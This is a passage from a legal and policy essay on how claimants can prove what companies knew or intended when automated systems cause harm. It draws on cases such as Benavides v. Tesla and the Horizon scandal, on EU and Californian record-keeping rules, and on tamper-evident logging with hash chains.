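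Wang thought the other conversations might still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections for users that she relied on: the logs were cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a court order limited what the publishers could do with the data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The publishers soon asked for sanctions and for deleted chats as well, according to Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026).

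OpenAI's best argument is that millions of people with no part in the dispute lost control of what they had typed, and few of them could have challenged this in court. A hold limited to a random sample of conversations would have protected more of them, though it might have missed the rare ones the publishers most wanted.

Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, so the dispute wasn't about anyone's state of mind, and a sample like this would be of limited use in proving it. If one conversation in 10,000 shows a particular danger, an expert can estimate how many there are overall, and the company could have done the same. But any given conversation had at most about a one in 500 chance of being in the sample, and its user would be hard to identify. A family in a case like *Raine* needs one user's complete record and the names of any employees who read it.

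### The crash data Tesla said it didn't have

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much can depend on a single file. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

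The car's computer had bundled its camera and sensor recordings into a "snapshot", sent it to Tesla within moments and marked its own copy for deletion. When lawyers for the victims asked for the data in 2023, Tesla's staff searched two indexes, found no entry and concluded that the car had never sent it. The lawyers eventually recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker known online as greentheonly, working from a copy, found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

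The video he built from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 miles an hour is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The victims' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the data "amazingly helpful" to the company, saying it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

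The victims asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or treat the defect as proved, alleging that the company had hidden the file and tried to destroy it. Tesla admitted having had the data all along but said its failure to hand it over was an honest mistake. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data. She described the failure as negligent, noted that the victims had the data three months before trial, and ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining it.

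A company can therefore have a file for five years without a judge finding that anyone there knowingly concealed it. Another Florida judge was much harsher in a different case against Tesla in October 2025. The company had produced 123,000 pages of testing material more than 20 months after he ordered disclosure, and he found "contumacious and deliberate disregard" of his orders, CleanTechnica (2025) reported.

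#### What the punitive damages rested on

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides* found Tesla 33 per cent at fault. It awarded $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Its statute defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives, safety or rights.

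In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) says that Judge Bloom ruled the handling of the crash data irrelevant to punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and had not injured anyone. But the jury had already heard three witnesses who testified only about that, and Bloom let the victims' lawyers argue in closing that it showed consciousness of guilt about the car's defects. One of the victims' experts later told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, the handling of the data affected the award even though Bloom had ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages.

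The award could legitimately rest only on how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier accidents. Bloom admitted some of those accidents only as evidence of what the company knew. The records predate April 2019, as they must to show what Tesla knew before the crash. Tesla argues that the earlier crashes were too different to count as a warning, that its car met every industry standard, and that a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages on nearly identical facts. Bloom had earlier distinguished that case, partly because she saw evidence here that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them.

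She upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in July supporting Tesla.

### When the data is really gone

Bloom used the part of Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that punishes disobedience of court orders, so she didn't have to decide what happens when a record no longer exists. Rule 37(e) covers that situation for electronic data that a party should have preserved for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to keep, and can't restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to cure the harm, such as letting jurors hear about the deletion. The harshest measures are telling jurors to presume that the lost data was unfavourable, dismissing the case, and entering judgment. A judge can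 order these only after finding that the party acted "with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the information, which requires more than gross negligence.

If the logs that would show a company's intent are missing, a claimant may have to prove what the company intended when it lost them. Suppose the bank deletes its fraud scores after 90 days, and the customer with the new phone threatens to sue in the second month. If nobody tells the engineers to stop the deletion, the bank has probably been careless, and the customer gets a limited remedy. If a manager reads her letter and cuts the period to 30 days, the inference of intent is strong. If the bank chose the 90-day period years earlier and deleted the scores before anyone expected a claim, Rule 37(e) gives her no remedy, because it didn't require the bank to keep them, though another law may have.

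In a suit against AutoZone, a car parts retailer, a U.S. District Court in Nevada found that the company had lost evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case, but it found no intent to deprive the plaintiff of that evidence and imposed only the lesser kind of sanction. Sidley's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* describes a similar result in California. BrandTotal, an advertising analytics company, had not kept all the data it had collected, and nobody could recover what was missing. The loss harmed Meta, but the judge refused to let jurors presume that the missing data was unfavorable to BrandTotal, because Meta had not shown that BrandTotal intended to deprive it of the data.

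In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), the self-driving car company WeRide accused former executives of taking its technology to a rival, AllRide. In June 2019, during the case, AllRide learned that it had never disabled an automatic setting that deleted its staff's old emails. It told the court in August, the night before a hearing on WeRide's demands for documents. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) reports that Judge Edward Davila struck out the defendants' answers and entered default against them. The staff had also wiped email accounts and moved to a messaging app that erased messages. Together, these facts made an accident hard to believe, though the auto-delete setting alone would look like carelessness.

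Delaware's Court of Chancery, where Krafton's chief executive admitted deleting his ChatGPT logs, allows the harshest sanctions for reckless as well as intentional loss of evidence. This seems a sensible rule for companies that control their own logging, since someone who ignores an obvious risk of losing evidence has usually had a chance to prevent the loss. The federal rule demands more than recklessness because its drafters worried that companies would keep everything, at great expense, if an honest mistake could lose them a case.

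### Should the court believe the machine?

The judge must decide whether the jury may see a record. For machine output, that depends on what the output is offered to prove. If the bank offers the 0.93 score to prove that its customer was probably a thief, the score has to be reliable. If the customer offers it to prove what the bank's committee was told, it doesn't matter whether the score was right. Most evidence of knowledge is offered for the second purpose, and even an inaccurate score can show that the committee was warned.

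Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the tests for expert testimony, which include sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would cover output that a party offers without an expert witness, if a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The Justice Department had opposed it in committee. The rule is not in force, and even if approved, it could not take effect before December 2027.

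It would apply to some of the tests described earlier. A claimant who ran old messages through a newer classifier as evidence of how dangerous they looked would have to show that the classifier was reliable. It would hardly affect a log of who opened a file and when, which judges already admit as an ordinary business record if someone vouches for the system that made it, in testimony or a written certificate.

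#### Trade secrets

A vendor may also refuse to explain how its system works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker treated the weighting of its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score he could not examine. The state supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal history used to produce the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future reports to carry written warnings about the secrecy and the score's limits.

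Stewart treats *Loomis* as the typical case of a claimant defeated by lack of access, which is fair for the weights. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction although the defence had never seen the source code of the DNA-matching program. The paper wrongly lists the case among its successes, saying that the court ordered disclosure. A New Jersey appeals court did order disclosure of the same program's code in another case, under a confidentiality order.

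Civil claimants usually fare better, because judges can let their experts examine trade secrets on condition that they keep them confidential. Trade secrecy is also less of an obstacle to proving intent than it might seem. Model weights are seldom evidence of what anyone wanted, and a company would struggle to argue that an email from a manager who had read the error rates was a trade secret.

### Horizon

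One of the most damaging failures of disclosure involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use machine learning. Fujitsu built it, and the British Post Office installed it in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran it. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences, mostly in cases the Post Office prosecuted itself.

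These offences require dishonesty, and prosecutors usually had no confession and no trace of the money. They had only a shortfall on a screen, and asked jurors to infer that the person responsible for the branch had taken or hidden the cash. That inference is reasonable only if the software's figures are right. English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and in 1999 Parliament repealed a rule that made prosecutors prove it. A sub-postmaster who suspected a bug had to produce evidence of it, which Fujitsu held.

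Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log when more than 500 sub-postmasters sued, but the claimants eventually obtained it, along with thousands of records of individual faults. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

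A shortfall no longer proved theft once jurors could have known that the software might create one. A false entry didn't always prove greed either. Some sub-postmasters had signed accounts they knew were wrong because they couldn't explain the gap and couldn't otherwise have opened the next day.

The same disclosure included written advice from 2013 in which a barrister, Simon Clarke, told the Post Office that Fujitsu's expert witness had known of bugs in the Horizon accounting system and not told the courts. The advice is strong evidence of what the Post Office knew from then on, but people convicted on the expert's evidence did not learn of the advice for years.

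Michigan's MiDAS, another rule-based system, also treated a mismatch in the figures as proof of dishonesty. A learned model could repeat the pattern more easily. With a fixed program, an expert can at least point to the faulty line of code, but a learned model may be wrong about 4 per cent of the people it flags without containing a bug. An accused person would therefore need the model's validation record and the outcomes of similar cases rather than an error log.

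### Shifting the burden in Europe

Lawmakers can also put a company at a disadvantage in court for withholding records, whatever its reason. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach in claims over defective products, including software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

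A claimant who has shown enough to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

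Another presumption is the best suited to opaque models. If technical complexity makes a defect, or its causal link to the harm, excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court will presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a similar rule had applied in *Benavides*, the victims would not have needed to argue about whether Tesla had hidden the snapshot, because the failure to produce it could have been enough to presume a defect. But the directive covers only defect and causation. Liability under it is strict, so claimants don't have to prove what anyone at the company wanted, knew or risked, and presuming a defect doesn't establish any of that. The presumption would not help a prosecutor or someone trying to prove fraud.

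The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. The customer whose bank froze her account has suffered a financial loss, and a rejected job applicant may have suffered discrimination, so neither could normally use it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have given people suing over AI similar help in proving fault, but it dropped the proposal in 2025. That law would have helped them prove a breach of a duty of care, but not purpose.

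The disclosure order may still matter indirectly for intent. A manufacturer that hands over test results to contest a defect may also hand over an email in which an engineer warned about those results. Each country's rules on documents obtained in litigation will determine whether the claimant can then use that email to support a fraud claim or pass it to the police.

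## What logs would have to record

A disclosure order helps a claimant only if the company still has the records. A bank that deletes its fraud scores after 90 days may have nothing to hand over and may have broken no rule. European and Californian lawmakers have begun to require companies to keep records of automated decisions, but most of these duties cover what a system did, and a claimant trying to prove intent needs records of what people knew and chose.

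### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to monitoring by the provider (roughly, the developer) after release, and to monitoring by the deployer during use.

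Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that look for faces in a crowd. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. They don't have to record the score or the threshold, so a European police force could meet this minimum without logging a threshold change like the one British police chiefs made in 2024.

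Under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the *EU AI Act* (2024 text, AGORA database), providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If an employer rents hiring software that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold all the logs. Six months is also short for a discrimination claim. An applicant rejected in January who reads in August that the software marks down older people may find that the employer deleted the logs before it had any reason to expect her claim.

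Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Mahale (2026) objects in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the description of a system is therefore kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. This makes it harder to find out which part of a system caused a decision, but it matters less for proving intent. Annex IV of the Act requires the documentation to include the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A signed report of a racial gap would be excellent evidence of knowledge. However, the provider writes this documentation for a regulator, and the Act requires nothing comparable from a deployer who later changes the threshold.

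*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes recital 71 of the Act, which says that companies should keep records so that others can trace how systems work, check compliance and monitor performance. These aims do not include proving what anyone knew, which explains some of the gaps. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as Lavender. Its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud, so the imaginary bank could probably freeze accounts without any duty under Article 12.

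These logging duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs a hiring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid the logging duty indefinitely. The regulation also allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to order the companies it directly supervises to keep data and documents for an investigation.

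Mahale points out that Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, has applied since August 2026. For about 16 months, people can demand explanations while nobody has to keep the logs behind them. A company might argue that the right does not apply yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part of the Act.

### California and the trading floor

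California's rule covers fewer decisions but is already in force. Since 1 October 2025, employers have had to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The J. J. Keller Compliance Network, which advises employers, adds that the period used to be two years and that the duty also covers selection criteria and employers' agents, such as hiring firms. Workers generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, so the records should outlast that deadline.

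The phrase "selection criteria" may be the most useful part of the rule for proving intent, because it covers the score an applicant needs to get an interview. But a duty to keep records does not require an employer to create them. If nobody wrote down why that score was set at 0.80, the employer has no record of the reason to preserve. A Texas statute lets the state's attorney general demand a description of a system and its known limitations, but it does not require logs either.

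European regulators have gone further with algorithmic trading. The EU's main trading directive, MiFID II, and its detailed rules have applied since January 2018. They require high-frequency firms to keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancellations, for five years. Orders carry codes that identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. For each material change to its trading software, a firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Risk staff must also write a validation report every year for senior management to approve.

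If Coscia had traded under these rules, prosecutors could have looked up who approved the code that cancelled his large orders, and would have depended less on his programmer's memory. They would still have needed the programmer to explain why the code was written, because the rules require companies to record the nature of a change but not the reason for it. But the rules show that companies can record who approved a change, even in an industry that handles millions of orders a day.

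### Unfinished standards

The details of AI logging will depend heavily on technical standards, because a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was open for voting from November 2025 to February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). It had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, already gives it a 2026 number on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, but still describes the European version as a draft.

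The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard, prEN 18229-1. They sent members a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in May, and Mahale reports that the consultation closed on 20 August. To speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the final vote after a positive consultation. Mahale found no AI Act standard that the EU had officially recognised as of September.

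The standards may not fill the gap. The Commission asked for a logging standard covering "all elements referred to in Article 12", without adding any contents. Mahale calls this circular, since Article 12 leaves most of the contents open. The drafters could go further than the Commission asked, but the international draft concerns "logging of events in AI systems", according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A manager's decision to ignore a warning is not clearly an event in an AI system.

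Engineers tend to read the duty the same way. *Record-Keeping*, a guide to Article 12, recommends logging each use of the model and giving every data set and training run an identifier. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, errors and model versions is not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from poor human oversight.

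### Which records bear on which mental state

The table below compares the records a claimant would want with those required by the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's employment rule and the EU's trading rules. Other laws, such as those on bank records, may add to these duties.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data version | Nothing about state of mind alone, but it lets an expert rerun the decision | EU trading firms must identify the algorithm behind an order; AI Act providers must document versions, with no express duty to log the version behind each decision |
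| Input and output | What the company could have known; knowledge, once somebody reads the totals | California employers; EU trading firms, for orders; the AI Act names only inputs that led to a biometric match |
| Threshold in force | Recklessness, if the person who set it knew the error rates | California employers, as a selection criterion |
| Who changed it, and the stated reason | Purpose, and who held it | EU trading firms must record who made and approved a software change, but not why; AI Act providers must document reasons for key design choices |
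| Validation results and who received them | Knowledge or recklessness | AI Act providers must keep signed test reports; EU trading firms need senior managers' approval of the yearly report |
| Warnings and replies | Knowledge, recklessness or wilful blindness | No general duty; AI Act deployers must report certain risks and serious incidents |
| Reviewer's identity | Whose knowledge counts | AI Act, for remote biometric identification only |
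| Time spent and overrides | Whether managers knew that the review was superficial | No specific duty |

The AI Act duties in the table start in December 2027 at the earliest. The records with the weakest legal backing are among the most useful for proving intent, especially warnings, replies and the reasons for changing a threshold.

Even every record in the table might not be enough. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two AI agents at a firm. One can read confidential documents about a deal, and the other can send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first read a document and the second sent a message, both with permission. The conduct would be unlawful if information from the document reached the desk, but the log does not show whether it did. Janssen argues that a log can settle such a question only if it labels events in legally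 meaningful terms and records the links between them.

The bank has a similar problem if one entry shows that somebody sent the error rates and another shows that the committee approved the threshold. The approval should name the validation record the committee relied on. An entry showing that a person reviewed a freeze proves little unless it also shows that the reviewer had the authority and enough time to lift the freeze.

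Janssen's criterion is better as advice to log designers than as a test of evidence. He argues that a log without labels and links can raise suspicion but cannot establish the fact. However, courts rarely rely on a log alone. A witness may remember the committee discussing the error rates, and a jury can infer the rest. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts different kinds of log and compare their answers, but he has not yet reported results.

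#### Recording enough to run it again

An expert testing an old decision must know that she is examining the same model that made it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the AI Act points toward a need to prove which version ran but does not yet define how to do so.

If a system chooses partly at random, the log would also have to include the random numbers it used. Mahale simulated a four-step agent in which one step retrieved information, a later step acted on it, and the other two had no effect on the result. When the expert reruns the later steps with new random numbers, a step that had no effect can look exactly as influential as the decisive one. Reusing the original random numbers prevents this error, but the decisive step then appears to have had no effect in about one run in ten.

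The step an expert identifies also depends on the rule the expert uses. Mahale compared a rule that finds the last step still affecting the outcome with one that finds the step whose own action mattered most, and the two gave different steps in 52 of 60 runs. If a vendor supplied the retrieval step and the bank built the step that acted, the claimant would seek evidence from a different company under each rule. Either rule identifies only a part of the system, so the claimant would still need to find out what the people responsible for that part knew.

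### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A company facing a lawsuit could alter its log, so the log needs protection against later edits. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

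Here are three entries from the bank's log. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 January: the committee sets the threshold at 0.90 | none | a41f |
| 2 | 2 February: an analyst warns about honest customers and proposes a phone check | a41f | 7c08 |
| 3 | 3 February: the head of fraud rejects the proposal | 7c08 | e93b |

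Suppose the software freezes a customer's account on 4 March, she sues, and a manager wants the warning to look later than it was. He changes the date in entry 2 to 2 April. An expert who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 gets 51d2, but entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 7c08, which shows that entry 2 was changed.

A more careful manager would also rewrite entry 3, giving it an April date and the new fingerprint 51d2. Its own fingerprint then changes from e93b to, say, 0b6e. No later entry records the old fingerprint, so the forged chain is consistent. A longer chain would hardly slow him down, because a computer can recalculate thousands of entries in moments.

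Somebody outside the bank therefore needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the bank's auditor received e93b on 3 February, the expert can compare it with 0b6e and know that somebody has altered the log. The auditor does not need to see any of the entries. The copy also proves that the original warning existed by 3 February, which matters when the question is what the bank knew on 4 March.

An entry is protected only once a copy of it leaves the company. If the bank sends a copy every night, a manager can rewrite the day's entries until that night's copy is sent. The chain also can't reveal a warning that nobody entered, or prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it.

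### Commitments made in advance

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposed using similar mathematics to commit to a decision rule before anyone applies it. In a cryptographic commitment, the bank combines its model file and threshold with a long random number, calculates the fingerprint, and publishes only the fingerprint, which commits the bank to the rule without revealing it. Without the random number, anybody who had the model could try thresholds of 0.90, 0.91 and so on until a fingerprint matched. If a dispute arises, the bank gives the model file, threshold and random number to the court's expert, who recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the published one.

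The bank then cannot show the expert a cleaner model than the one it used. It can also prove that it chose the threshold before it saw the customer's transfer, which is good evidence that nobody picked it to catch her. Kroll and colleagues also discuss the American visa lottery, where officials could commit to a source of random numbers in advance so that they could not keep redrawing until they liked the winners.

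A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank show that the rule it committed to produced a given decision, without revealing the rule. Producing the proof takes far more computing than making the decision, which makes it expensive for large models.

Commitments prove that a company followed its rule consistently, but they do not show why it chose that rule. A bank that wanted to drive away customers from a poor neighbourhood could commit to a model designed for that purpose and apply it consistently to everyone.

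### One account freeze, rebuilt

Suppose that the bank had kept all of these records, and that the customer who had moved house and bought a new phone obtains them in discovery. The entries that concern her might look like this:

- **9 January.** Version 14 of the model goes live with a threshold of 0.90. The approval names a validation record that forecasts 5,000 freezes a month, about 200 of them mistaken. Three of the five committee members opened it before voting.
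- **2 February.** An analyst proposes holding the transfer and phoning the customer, instead of freezing the account, whenever the score is below 0.95. He estimates that this would take 1,000 calls a month and spare about 75 honest customers.
- **3 February.** The head of fraud has the proposal open for six minutes and rejects it. Her stated reason is that the call centre is full.
- **4 March, 02:07.** Version 14 scores the customer's transfer 0.93, and the software freezes her account.
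- **4 March, 09:31.** A reviewer opens the case for 14 seconds and confirms the freeze.
- **18 March.** A second reviewer speaks to the customer and unfreezes the account.

Nothing here suggests that anyone wanted to harm her. The three committee members who opened the forecast probably knew that the system would lock out about 200 honest customers a month, though whether that counts as knowledge depends on how the claim defines it. Opening the file doesn't prove that they read it, but they would have trouble explaining their votes if they said they had never heard of the errors. The other two may have been negligent.

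The strongest evidence concerns the head of fraud. She learned that phone calls could spare about 75 honest customers a month, and the bank would have called this customer based on her score. At five minutes each, 1,000 calls take about 83 hours, roughly half of one employee's monthly hours. If the call centre's records show that it had spare staff in February, the head of fraud's stated reason looks false, and a jury could find that she consciously disregarded the risk.

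She also has a defence. If the scores were accurate, thieves controlled about 925 of those 1,000 accounts and may have changed the phone numbers on them. A jury might accept that as a good reason to freeze first. But she did not give that reason in February, so the claimant's lawyer would ask when she thought of it.

The reviewer saw a score that implied a 7 per cent chance that the customer was honest, so she had grounds for thinking that the freeze was right, although spending only fourteen seconds on the case was careless. If the log shows that the reviewer had 600 cases that morning, the customer should ask who assigned them. If the customer suspects that her new address counted against her, an expert can rerun version 14 of the model with the old address. The result would show whether the address affected the score, but not whether anyone intended it to.

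A log that recorded only the system's activity would contain the score, the time and the freeze. With that log, the customer could prove what had happened to her, but almost nothing about anyone's state of mind.

### Objections to keeping more

#### Cost and volume

Transaction logs are inexpensive to store. If the bank scores ten million transactions a day and keeps two kilobytes on each, a year's logs take up about 7.3 terabytes, which costs a couple of hundred dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. Video, sensor recordings and the full transcripts of AI agents take up much more space, and keeping old models in working order requires staff and hardware.

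Companies could limit the cost by keeping different records for different periods. Threshold changes, warnings and approvals take up almost no space, so a company could keep them for ten years. It could keep the inputs and scores for freezes or rejections for as long as the person affected can sue, and delete most of the rest after a few months. But it should keep a random sample of the favourable decisions, because an employer that saves only the applications it rejected loses the evidence of how many older people it accepted.

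#### Privacy and trade secrets

A detailed log contains a lot of information about people who aren't involved in any dispute, as the fight over ChatGPT's logs showed. It may also record every second an analyst spends at work. Sealed custody would reduce both problems. The company encrypts the log and gives the key to an outside custodian, who releases it only under a court order. Some risk of exposure remains because the custodian becomes a target for hackers and for police with warrants.

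Deletion is harder to reconcile with a hash chain, because removing an old entry would break it. The bank can avoid this by storing personal details separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain, but nobody can rerun the decision afterwards. Mahale concedes that his proposal to keep execution records for ten years raises a question under European data protection law that he has not analysed.

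When an agent runs on a person's own computer, there may be no company that holds the log. *Right to History* (2026) argues that such users should have a verifiable record of what their agents did. A shopper could use it to prove that she never approved a login to a stranger's account. But she could also delete it if it incriminated her. The AI Act would not prohibit this, because it does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers.

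Secrecy about a threshold can be legitimate, because thieves who knew that the bank acts at 0.90 would try to stay just below it. That justifies not publishing the number, but not withholding it from a court's expert who must keep it confidential. A commitment lets the bank fix the number publicly without revealing it.

#### People would write less down

If managers know that a claimant may read their reasons, some will discuss the difficult points by phone and write "business need" in the log. Others will ask a lawyer to commission the error analysis and then claim privilege over it. This is probably the most serious objection to a logging rule, which could leave claimants with less candid evidence than they have now. The evidence from Coscia's programmer and Krafton's chief executive was useful partly because they were not writing or talking with a court in mind.

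A better form could make evasion harder by asking for the expected number of mistakes, the alternatives the manager considered and the name of the validation record, all of which an expert can check. If the manager enters a false number, she creates evidence against herself. Leaving the field blank at least shows that she saw the question.

Even a bland reason has some value because it limits what the company can say later. A bank that wrote "call centre is full" in February would struggle, as Krafton did, to rely on a different reason at trial. People would also still write candid messages, since they need to write to colleagues to get work done.

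#### Logs that punish the careful

A duty to log test results would give companies more reason not to test. Lawmakers can respond with a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet certain conditions. An American fair lending statute has had one since 1996. If a lender tests its own compliance and corrects any likely violation it finds, the results are generally privileged, so claimants and regulators cannot obtain them.

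The protection covers only tests that create new information, not analysis of existing loan files. Running altered applications through a model would arguably qualify, but counting the women the lender had already rejected would not.

Keeping test results secret to encourage testing has a serious drawback, because the people the model harmed before the correction lose the evidence too. Reducing penalties for companies that test, record and correct would preserve more of that evidence. Any such rule should require a correction within a fixed time. Otherwise it would protect a manager who read the results and did nothing, which is the conduct that the law of recklessness is meant to cover.

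Lawmakers could also make it riskier to keep no records by requiring judges to presume certain facts against a deployer that had a duty to keep a record and didn't. For example, a judge would presume that the committee had received the forecast unless the bank proved otherwise. A bank that kept records would then no longer be worse off than one that didn't.

The presumption should cover facts, not guilt. A court can fairly presume that a missing report reached the people who should have received it, but a missing log is weak evidence that anyone wanted to hurt the customer, since companies lose records for many ordinary reasons. A small employer that rents its hiring software may not control the logs, so the duty and the presumption would have to fall on whoever does. In a criminal trial, even a limited presumption would be hard to reconcile with the prosecution's burden of proof. A prosecutor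 could still use a deliberate deletion as evidence of a guilty mind, but would have to prove that it was deliberate.
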